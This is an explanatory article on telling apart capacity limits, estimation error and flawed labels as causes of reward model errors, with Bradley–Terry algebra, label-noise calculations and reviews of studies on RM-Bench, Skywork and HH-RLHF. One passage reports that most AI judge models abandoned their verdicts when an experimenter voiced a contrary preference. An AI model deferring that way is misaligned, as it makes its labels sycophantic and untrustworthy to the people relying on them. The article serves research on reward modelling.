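# Diagnosing Whether Reward Model Failures Come From Capacity Limits or Flawed Labels

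## What can make a reward model wrong?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses to prompts. People, or other AI systems, compare responses and record which is better, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores agree with those records as far as possible. Developers mostly use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, errors in the scores lead to errors in the responses users receive, and strong optimisation tends to expose more of the scoring errors.

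*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports the scores that URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a reward model with about eight billion parameters, gave to three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is wrong, scored 4.47, only 0.01 lower. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

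Length describes this error but doesn't explain it. The model may lack the relevant physics knowledge, or it may have seen too few pairs in which a single word determines which answer is correct. It may also have learned the preference from people who labelled its training data and liked longer answers, even wrong ones. Finally, the preference may come from the training process. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models after randomly swapping half of the labels, which left no consistent preference to learn. The scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels. Training can apparently produce a length preference even when the labels don't contain one.

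There is evidence for both of the main suspected causes, flawed labels and limited model capacity. In RM-Bench's Hard split, the wrong response in each pair is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one, and random guessing would score 50%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3%, while a new one of the same size, trained on 26 million carefully filtered pairs, scored 86.5%. This suggests that the earlier model's data was at fault. But a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same 26 million pairs scored only 57.8%, which suggests that capacity also matters. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls it an open research question which types of error produce the failures seen in RLHF.

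### Learning from comparisons

The usual training record is a preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a judge found better. Most reward models connect scores to labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

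Here σ is the logistic function, and the difference between the two scores is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change nothing, and a score of 4.48 means nothing on its own. If the cat scores follow this scale, the long wrong answer beats the short right one with a probability of only 54.5%. Best-of-N sampling would still pick the wrong answer, because it takes the highest score however small the margin.

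For each pair the training loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs. At a margin of 2 in favour of the chosen response the loss is 0.13. At 0 it is 0.69, and at −2 it is 2.13. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

Suppose many judges label one pair of answers, and a share p of them choose A. The loss is lowest when the model scores A higher than B by log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.1 if three in four judges choose A. This margin depends only on how the judges voted, not on whether they were right. If 60% of them vote for a longer, wrong answer, the model that minimizes the loss scores that answer 0.41 higher than the other.

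### What learning theory counts, and what it leaves out

Learning theory has a standard way of dividing a model's error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, set it out with four functions, which for a reward model come to this:

- b is the best conceivable scorer.
- f is the best scorer that the chosen type of model can represent, at any setting of its parameters.
- g is the setting with the lowest loss on the training pairs at hand.
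- h is the setting that the training run actually reaches.

Let R be the average loss on new pairs from the same source as the training pairs. Then

R(h) − R(b) = [R(f) − R(b)] + [R(g) − R(f)] + [R(h) − R(g)].

The brackets on the right are approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error. Approximation error, which the rest of this discussion calls capacity error, remains even with unlimited correct labels because the model cannot represent the right judgement. Estimation error remains because the model was trained on too few examples. A larger family of functions typically lowers approximation error and raises estimation error, since a more flexible model has more ways to fit chance patterns in a finite sample. For linear models with d parameters and n examples, Bottou and Bousquet give a bound on estimation error proportional to √(d/n), so four times the data halves the bound.

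Bottou and Bousquet define b as the function with the lowest expected loss on the distribution of inputs and outputs. In preference data the outputs are the recorded labels, so b is the scorer that perfectly reproduces the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. The decomposition measures a model's distance from b, not whether b is correct.

Label error therefore needs a second yardstick. Call it the reference judgement: the judgement that developers want the reward model to reproduce, such as that of careful experts with enough time and tools. Let Q be the average loss against the reference judgement, and t the best conceivable scorer by that measure. Then

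Q(h) − Q(t) = [Q(h) − Q(b)] + [Q(b) − Q(t)].

The last bracketed term is the error due to wrong labels. It depends only on the recorded labels and the reference judgement. Using a larger model, training for longer or collecting more labels from the same source does not change it.

Pairs like the cat example, with a short right answer and a long wrong one, show how the two brackets interact. Suppose experts would choose the right answer 95% of the time, but the recorded labels favour it only 40% of the time. A perfect learner ends up at b, with a margin of −0.41 for the right answer. Its loss by the experts' measure is 0.90, while the best possible loss is 0.20. A crude model that cannot detect length or correctness, and so gives both answers the same score, has a loss of 0.69, which is lower than the perfect learner's. So Q(h) − Q(b) can be negative, which means that a capacity limit can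 mask a label error and lifting the limit can make the scores worse.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, make a similar separation starting from the training objective. They treat each label as a possibly flipped copy of a true preference, with a flip probability that varies from example to example. They prove that the expected training loss equals the clean loss plus a second term, which is the flip probability times the extra loss under the wrong label, averaged over examples. Their labels are yes-or-no verdicts on single responses, such as clicks or likes, but the same algebra applies to pairs. They also note that noisy labels alone do not generally determine the flip probabilities, so they assume a small set of clean labels is available. Diagnosing how much label error there is therefore requires some reference judgements to compare with the training labels.

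Two further problems fall outside the decomposition. The first is a coverage gap. R averages over the kinds of pairs found in the training data, but a reward model in use may have to score responses unlike any of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model's scores on such responses as underdetermined. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves one estimation bound for the case without a shift in the responses and a separate bound for a reweighted training method that deals with the shift. The second problem is test-label error, which is error in the labels researchers use to evaluate the reward model. It can make a good model look bad or a bad one look good, but it doesn't change the model's scores.

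### Telling the causes apart by their cures

The most useful definitions name the change that would make each error go away.

| Source of error | What would remove it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity error | A model that can represent the right judgement | More correct labels |
| Estimation error | More pairs of the same kind | Training longer on the same pairs |
| Failed optimisation | A better training run with the same model and pairs | More accurate labels |
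| Random label error | Corrected labels, or enough extra ones for the mistakes to average out | A larger model on the same pairs |
| Systematic label error | Corrected labels, or a different way of judging | More labels from the same process |
| Coverage gap | Pairs of the missing kind | More pairs of the kinds already present |
| Test-label error | Corrected test labels | Any change to the reward model |

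The rows of the table overlap somewhat. Random label error, which does not depend on the content of the pair, behaves much like a shortage of data. If a fifth of the labels on a clear-cut pair are randomly flipped, four fifths are still correct, and the best margin keeps its sign. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend from the clean data persisted with a slightly looser fit, which the paper suggests is because noise takes additional samples to average out.

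Real labelling mistakes are probably most common when two responses are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by setting the probability of a correct label to σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in true quality and β is the quality of the annotation. Labels are random at β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. How often these errors occur depends on the pair, but they don't favour any particular trait. The Bradley–Terry model can still recover the correct ranking, because for any β above zero the best scorer is the true quality multiplied by β.

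Systematic label error depends on features of the responses being compared, and it doesn't tend to cancel out as random error does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions labellers who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators tend to pick the longer response and that they reward agreement with the user's beliefs (sycophancy). More labels from the same annotators would only make the reward model learn these biases more precisely.

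An error can also have two causes at once. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier counts in which the longer response was the chosen one in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. Some of that preference may be justified, since longer answers often contain more. Nonetheless, the scores of reward models trained on such data were strongly linked to length. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute length bias to the training data and the learning process together. On this view, it sometimes makes no sense to look for a single cause, but one can still ask which change would help most.

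### The meanings of "capacity"

When people say a reward model lacks capacity, they usually mean that it has too few parameters. The Skywork results give that reading some support. Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, trained on the same pairs, got 57.8%, 67.8% and 86.5% of the Hard split right.

Parameter count is a poor measure of capacity. A reward model normally starts from a pretrained language model, and pretraining supplies most of its knowledge. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 70.1%, while the Llama model of the same size, trained on the same pairs, reached 86.5%. The two also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but it does rule out size as the explanation. In principle, unlimited correct labels could teach a model the difference between superposition and entanglement, which would make a gap in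 that knowledge an estimation error. In practice, teaching physics through preference pairs is unrealistic and the solution is a different base model, so such gaps are usually classed as capacity limits.

A reward model is also limited by its output format, because giving each response one score forces every set of responses into a single ranking. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce all three verdicts, however large the network is. Disagreement between people causes a related problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish unanimous pairs from evenly split ones. That claim seems too strong for Bradley–Terry training, where unanimity widens the gap between the two scores and an even split pulls it to zero.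 But a gap of zero doesn't show whether two groups disagree sharply or nobody has much of a preference.

*RMGAP* (2026) shows that this is currently hard. The benchmark holds correctness fixed and varies style to suit different preferences, and the best of 24 reward models got 69.97% of pairs right. The single-score format cannot explain all of the difficulty, because generative reward models, which write out their verdicts, had trade-offs between accuracy and consistency that single-score models largely avoided.

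A reward model can also be wrong because it spends too little computation on each judgement. A standard reward model reads a response once and outputs a score, while a reasoning model can work through the problem first. In the Skywork team's comparison on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the average accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 74.8% at low reasoning effort to 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning pairs, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge pairs, where the eight-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 76.6% without deliberation. Extra thinking helps when the model can work out the answer, but much less when it needs a fact it never learned.

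### Wrong by whose judgement?

A label is wrong only relative to a reference judgement, and the choice of reference can be open to dispute. Pan and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM, and one of the two responses changes the time to 2 PM. That response is worse by almost any reference. In the second, one response offers concrete help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. Pan and colleagues assume that the true preference is for practical help, so an annotator who picks empathy has produced a noisy label, even if that annotator wanted comfort and reported the preference accurately. Their mathematics needs an assumption of this kind because it gives every example a true label of 0 or 1.

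The reference for judging labels could be the verdict of a named group, such as clinicians or the users of a particular product. A label can then be wrong for one purpose and correct for another. The reference could also be the proportion of relevant people who would choose each response. If they would split evenly, the right margin is zero, and we learn almost nothing about annotator quality from a single vote. Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. If we count "wrong" labels without accounting for it, we will mistake differences in taste for carelessness.

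### What hangs on the diagnosis

A team that finds a capacity error should look for a model that is larger, better pretrained, or spends more computation on each judgement, though this will raise the cost of scoring every response. A team that finds systematic label error should spend its money on better labels, which means expert time, clearer instructions and tools for checking facts. Confusing the two wastes money, because better labels do little for a model that cannot represent the distinctions they draw, and a larger model trained on systematically wrong labels can fit the errors more closely.

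In the Skywork comparison, a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. Better training data had made up for a fortyfold difference in size. A developer who blamed the older models' weakness on their size would have spent a lot of money on a larger model instead of improving the data.

Correcting a reward model's bias can create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, using correct answers in a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An older model showed the familiar bias towards longer answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, scored padded answers so low that a shorter wrong answer could outscore a longer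 correct one. More labels favouring brevity would make those models' bias worse.

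## What do flawed labels do to a reward model and to its measured accuracy?

The share of wrong labels in a dataset poorly predicts how much they harm a reward model. The same share can leave the model's ranking intact or make it wrong on every pair of one kind, depending on where the errors fall. Errors in the test labels can also distort the model's measured accuracy.

### Random flips

Suppose that a share p of careful judges prefer response A to response B, and that some fault in the labelling process reverses each label with probability f, whatever the pair contains. A recorded label can favour A for two reasons: the judge preferred A and the label survived, or the judge preferred B and the fault reversed it. Adding the two probabilities gives

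p′ = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − 2f)p.

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.2, p′ is 0.68. A is still preferred, but the best margin falls from log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.39 to log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = 0.75. As long as f is below one half, every pair's preference moves towards an even split without crossing it, since p′ − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

Random flips shrink the margins of strong preferences the most. When f = 0.2, a unanimous pair has a p′ of 0.8, so no margin can exceed 1.39. A pair with p = 0.99 drops from a margin of 4.60 to 1.35, while a pair with p = 0.55 drops from 0.20 to 0.12. Flips can also make the margins inconsistent with each other. If A scores 2 above B and B scores 2 above C, A must score 4 above C. After 20% flips, the best margins for these three pairs, fitted separately, are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, and no set of scores produces all three. Random flips can therefore create a small error of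 the type usually blamed on capacity. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise has margins of about 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58, which preserves the ranking.

Random flips mainly increase the number of labels a reward model needs. To learn which response is better, the model has to detect that p′ differs from one half, and the number of labels this takes grows with the inverse square of the difference. Flipping 20% of labels multiplies that number by about 2.8 for a nearly even pair, and by about 3.8 for a pair with p = 0.8, because the labels also become more variable. A theorem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons.

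### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose that the shorter response is better in 30% of pairs, and that labellers get two thirds of those pairs wrong because they prefer longer responses. They label the other 70% correctly, so the overall label error is still 20%. In the first group, the labels favour the longer response two to one. Unless some feature of the pairs in this group predicts which ones were mislabelled, the model that best fits the labels gives the longer response a margin of log 2, or 0.69, in all of them. This model is wrong on all 30%, so it makes more mistakes than the labellers did.

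The damage depends on whether the error rate within a group exceeds one half. If labellers got 45% of the short-is-better pairs wrong, the overall label error would be 13.5% and a perfect learner would make no mistakes. At 55%, the overall label error would be 16.5% and the perfect learner would get every short-is-better pair wrong, which is 30% of all pairs. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call noise "class-preserving" if it leaves the most likely label for every input unchanged, which is true in the 45% case but not the 55% case.

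Real models don't switch so cleanly, since what they learn from one kind of pair affects their scores on others. But experiments find that patterned errors lower accuracy more than random ones. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model and uses the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward. With the original labels, this implicit reward ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered that to 62.3%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 57.0%. When the flips depended on length and favoured shorter responses, flipping just 10% lowered accuracy to 51.7%.

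Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as length-dependent flips increase (it was 54.3% at both 20% and 30% flips), so the exact size of the drop at 10% is probably partly due to chance. The difference between length-dependent and random flips is still large. A variant of DPO designed for noisy labels did well against random flips but fell to 44.9% accuracy with 40% length-dependent flips, which is worse than guessing.

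The gap also appears at much lower error rates. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) studies a model that picks one of several options in response to a message. It estimates that 3.5% random label noise lowers accuracy by 0.1 points, while 3.5% noise that swaps easily confused options lowers it by 1.3 points. That model is a classifier, not a reward model, and the paper interpolated both figures from runs with other noise levels.

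*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions, such as long exposure to distressing material, might cause patterned errors by shifting what raters prefer. If most of the shifts were in the same direction, averaging across raters would not remove them, even if the raters worked independently. Checks for agreement alone would miss them, because the affected raters would agree. The paper proposes a test for this effect but has no measurements showing that it occurs.

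### Wrong labels in the test set

The algebra for random flips also applies to evaluation. Let A now stand for a reward model's true accuracy, and let f be the share of wrong test labels. If the label errors are independent of the model's mistakes, the model agrees with a test label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)f.

If 20% of a test set's labels are flipped, a model that is 90% accurate scores 74% (0.72 + 0.02), the same as a 74% accurate model would score on clean labels. A perfect model would score only 80%. Someone who took the 74% at face value might spend money on a larger model to close a 26-point gap, when the measured score could rise by at most six points.

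If f is known, true accuracy can be calculated as (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − 2f). This correction magnifies sampling error. At f = 0.2, each point of uncertainty in the measured score becomes about 1.7 points in the corrected score.

Toner and Storkey derive the same straight-line relationship for any number of classes, and confirm it by training a network to recognise handwritten digits with 36% of the labels randomly changed. They also prove that uniform, symmetric noise is the only type that guarantees that the most accurate model on noisy labels is also the most accurate on clean ones. In one of their examples, with 42% patterned noise, they used the noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen depth was 18 points less accurate on clean labels than the best one.

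Neural networks did much better than this result might suggest. Toner and Storkey used noisy labels to decide when to stop training, and in 93% of their settings the resulting network was about as good as one chosen with clean labels. These successes included several kinds of patterned noise. But the method stopped working once the noise was no longer class-preserving, as in the length example.

A second labeller can help show whether a classifier's apparent mistakes come from the model or from the test labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, an AI model from a different family relabelled 1,065 test items and agreed with the original label on 96.5% of them. The two labellers disagreed on 11% of the classifier's apparent mistakes. On the other 89%, they agreed with each other and not with the classifier, so those are probably real errors, unless the two labellers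 tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the model and the test share a bias

The correction fails if the model's mistakes resemble those in the test labels. Suppose the labellers in the length example also label the test set. The biased model, which always picks the longer response, agrees with every label in the 70% of pairs where the longer response is better, and with two-thirds of the labels in the other 30%. It therefore scores 90%, although its true accuracy is 70%. A perfect model would rank below it, scoring only 80%, because it would disagree with the labellers each time they were wrong.

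In this case, the formula gives (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 117%, which is impossible, so the problem is easy to see. A smaller bias could produce a corrected figure that looks reasonable but is still wrong.

There is a more general correction with two error rates, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for AI labellers. Let u be the probability that a test label agrees with the model when the model is right, and v the probability that it disagrees when the model is wrong. Then

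true accuracy = (measured accuracy + v − 1) / (u + v − 1).

For the biased model, u is 1 and v is one third, and the formula correctly gives 70%. But u and v depend on the model as well as the labels, so a team would have to estimate them separately for each reward model, using pairs with reference judgements. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), using the same estimates for different models can introduce systematic bias, which can become severe when u + v − 1 is small.

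When an AI labels the test set, the reward model and the labels are more likely to share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the truth overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against real answers. A preference pair has only one wrong choice, so two models that err on the same pair always agree.

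RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, may be a real case of flawed labels raising a biased model's score. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items where stronger models were less likely to give the official answer. They flagged about 5% of items overall, but 32% of the chat pairs in RM-Bench's Hard split. An AI check against several strong models' judgements found that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear answer. RM-Bench pairs a deliberately brief response with a detailed one containing a planted error, and some of the suspect labels favour a brief response so thin that the detailed one is still better. A reward model that penalises length too heavily would gain points on such pairs.

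Most reward models agreed with about 38% of the flagged labels, but the eight-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama agreed with 78%. This model's 37-point lead over an older one on RM-Bench's Hard split seemed to show the value of better training data. Land and Bikel suggest that the Skywork model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. They couldn't test either explanation because the training data isn't public.

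Wrong benchmark labels alone can't account for the improvement. Land and Bikel flagged about 13% of pairs, averaged over the four subjects in the Hard split, so even if the new model had matched every flagged label and the old one had matched none, that would explain only 13 of the 37 points. Overlap between the training data and the benchmark could explain more, because a model that had seen the test labels would also do better on the correct ones. The Skywork comparison is therefore weaker evidence for a data problem than it first appears.

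### What happens when labels are flipped on purpose

Wu studied where unreliable labels might come from and how they affect reward models. In the first experiment, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their selection, and asked them to justify their choice. Participants noticed the swap in 18 of the 200 cases (9%). One participant had chosen an answer linking Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

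The participants had already chosen when Wu made the swap, so an ordinary labelling project would have recorded their real choices, and the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. In 69 of the 200 cases, participants didn't report a swap but gave reasons that still matched the response they had originally picked. The study suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

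Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. When they were told, falsely but without pressure, that they had picked the other response, nine of them almost never accepted the claim. When the experimenter expressed a preference for the other response and asked them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time (this figure excludes two models because of a coding error). AI labels could therefore contain systematic errors if the labelling prompt hints at the expected answer.

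In the main experiment, Wu trained reward models with 86 million and two billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. Wu first randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels. The smaller model's accuracy on the unaltered test labels fell by 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30% and 17.4 points, to chance level, at 50%. The average margin fell much faster. Wu estimates that it halved at 16.3% flips in the smaller model and at 32.6% in the larger one.

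The difference between accuracy and margin follows from the algebra, since random flips shrink margins without changing their sign. The 32.6% figure is harder to explain. Flipping a fraction f of the labels should shrink every margin to at most 1 − 2f times its original size, so a model that matched the label probabilities exactly would lose at least half of its average margin by the time 25% of labels were flipped. The figure must therefore partly reflect the training run or the curve Wu fitted to the results. Wu suggests that greater capacity may make a model more robust to flips, but the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining and training settings.

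With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy but reversed its choice on 11.3% of test pairs. As judged by the test labels, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably happen between any two training runs.

The test labels also contain errors, which makes the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. Wu infers label noise of 10–15% from an earlier finding that researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators about 63% of the time, but that estimate looks too low. If researchers and annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate f, they would agree with probability (1 − f)² + f², and 63% agreement would put f at about 25%. The test would then show only about half of any change in true accuracy, so the true losses would be about 1.8 points at 10% flips and 9 points at 30%. The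 model's measured accuracy of about 67% before any flips would correspond to a true accuracy of about 84%. These figures are rough, because some of the disagreement is presumably over taste and the errors may not be independent.

Wu's two correlations between length and score, 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with 50% of labels flipped, are not directly comparable. The first is a Pearson correlation, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings by length and by score. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped and fell to 0.15 with 50% flipped.

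Wu then flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest margins (close pairs) or those with the largest (clear pairs). Flipping the close pairs nearly eliminated the signal in both models, while flipping the clear pairs left it largely intact. In the smaller model, flipping the close pairs changed 40% of choices, and flipping the clear pairs changed 23%. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns.

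This result is surprising, because flipping the clear pairs ought to do much more harm. In a simple model where quality gaps follow a bell curve, the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps account for 58% of the total gap, and the 30% with the smallest gaps account for 7%. A reversed label on a clear pair also produces a larger loss than one on a close pair. The finding held for both architectures, but on a single dataset, so it needs replication before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check. Wu also reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas annotators still get many difficult pairs right, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of ordinary uncertainty over close pairs.

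Wu also tested the effect on best-of-N sampling. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest from up to 64, and a "gold" reward model scored the selections. With unflipped labels, best-of-N sampling raised the gold score by 0.335. With 50% of labels flipped, the gain was essentially zero, although the flawed reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses increased.

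However, the gold model was itself trained on HH-RLHF's original labels. It would have learned any systematic errors in those labels, so it can't reveal them in another model. It also favors the unflipped condition, where the model choosing the responses was trained on the same labels as the gold model scoring them. The test measures how far random flips move a reward model from the original annotators' preferences, which may differ from how much worse the chosen responses are.

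### Replaced labels are not flipped labels

Noise experiments can be hard to compare because a "corrupted" label may be one that was reversed or one that was replaced at random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on labels that record the strength of a preference on a seven-point scale, from −3 to +3. In their random noise test, they replaced a share of the labels with scores drawn uniformly from the scale. A replacement points in the right direction three times in seven, points in the wrong direction three times in seven, and is a tie one time in seven, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of them. With two-way labels, half of the random replacements would be correct, so replacing 50% of the labels would flip 25% of them.

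| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline. This is true on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench, another widely used benchmark, fell by 3.9 points overall and by 8.2 points on reasoning questions. Some of this drop could be variation between training runs.

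Replacing half of the labels reversed about 21% of preferences, and the model lost 8.6 points on RewardBench. Wu's smaller model lost only 2.5 points with 20% of preferences flipped. The difference may come from the amount of data, since Wu's model averaged over 160,800 training pairs and this one over about 8,700. Wu's less reliable test labels would also have hidden part of the loss.

The same paper tests "systematic shift noise", in which a label moves one step up or down the scale with equal probability. Despite the name, this isn't systematic label error in the sense used here, because the shifts don't favour any kind of response. They never reverse a preference, although they can turn a slight one into a tie. Even when every label had moved by one step, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench and 64.7% on RM-Bench, almost the same as with the original labels. A lot of error about how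 much better one response was evidently had little effect on the model's accuracy, as long as the labels didn't reverse the preference.

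## Does a larger reward model make fewer errors?

A larger reward model trained on the same labels should make fewer errors if the original model was too small for the task, but most of the same errors if wrong labels caused them. Researchers can check which is the cause by training models of several sizes on the same data, a test called a scaling ablation.

Larger reward models usually do better, especially when one response is plainly right and the other is wrong. The gain is often small or absent when the test measures agreement with people's preferences. Flawed labels are one possible cause, but there are several others.

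### Running the comparison

The aim is to change the size of the model and nothing else.

1. Fix the training pairs, their labels and the test set.
2. Choose models of different sizes from one family, so that they share an architecture and, as far as possible, a pretraining recipe.
3. Tune the training settings separately for each size. Otherwise a badly chosen learning rate can make a large model look incapable.
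4. Train each size several times with different random seeds, to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. Compare the models' errors pair by pair, as well as their overall accuracy.

The last step makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a small model gets 70% of 2,000 test pairs right and a large one gets 72%. If the two models were tested on different pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, and the gain could easily be luck. If they were tested on the same pairs, and only the large model was right on 120 of them and only the small model on 80, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and luck would be a much less likely explanation. The comparison also shows which errors went away. Pairs that every size gets wrong are good candidates for a label check.

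A faulty set-up can have a larger effect than size. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 82,000 preference pairs, starting from several language models. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 46.4% on RewardBench with its "thinking" mode on, worse than guessing, and 91.7% with it off. An older Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 93.2%, so pretraining made a difference too. The team suspects that Qwen3's developers had optimised it more for mathematics and code than for general human preferences.

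### Falling, flat and rising errors

| As size grows, errors | Usual reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | The smaller models lacked capacity | The larger models had better pretraining or needed fewer examples |
| Stay flat | The labels are the problem, not capacity | Test-label error hides the gain, or there is too little data for a larger model to benefit |
| Rise | The larger models learned systematic label errors more faithfully | Overfitting, poor tuning, or a test set that shares a bias the larger models have lost |

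If error falls as model size grows with the number of pairs fixed, the cause is ambiguous, because capacity error and estimation error both contribute to the total. A larger model might make fewer errors only because it learns more from each example. Repeating the comparison with more data tests this. If the smaller models catch up, they already had enough capacity.

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of several sizes to predict the preferences of individual users, most of whom were played by language models. Larger models generally did better, but the scores of all sizes began to converge as the training set grew. This suggests that the main benefit of size was learning from fewer examples. However, the scores would also converge if inconsistent test labels limited how well any model could score.

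Inconsistent test labels can also produce a flat line on their own, because random label errors shrink the measured gain from a larger model and make a small gain easy to miss.

If errors rise with model size, a second test set helps explain why. The people who labelled the training data should label one set, and careful experts should label the other. A larger model that reproduces the labellers' mistakes more closely will agree more with the labellers and less with the experts. An overfitted model will agree less with both. A larger model that no longer reproduces one of the labellers' biases will agree less with the labellers and more with the experts.

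Labelling mistakes should make errors grow with model size only when the pattern in the bad labels is hard to detect. For example, labellers might be impressed by a subtle but invalid argument that a small model can't follow. A preference for longer responses will probably appear at every size, because even a small model can detect length.

### Size comparisons since 2020

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model's size would raise accuracy roughly as much as tripling the data.

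Increasing the reward model's size helped most with clear mistakes. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, a 1.3-billion-parameter model failed to prefer the original 7.1% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model 2.8% of the time. When labellers had made small edits to improve a summary, the two models preferred the edited version 79.4% and 82.8% of the time. Human evaluators preferred it 84.1% of the time, so a larger model had little room left to improve.

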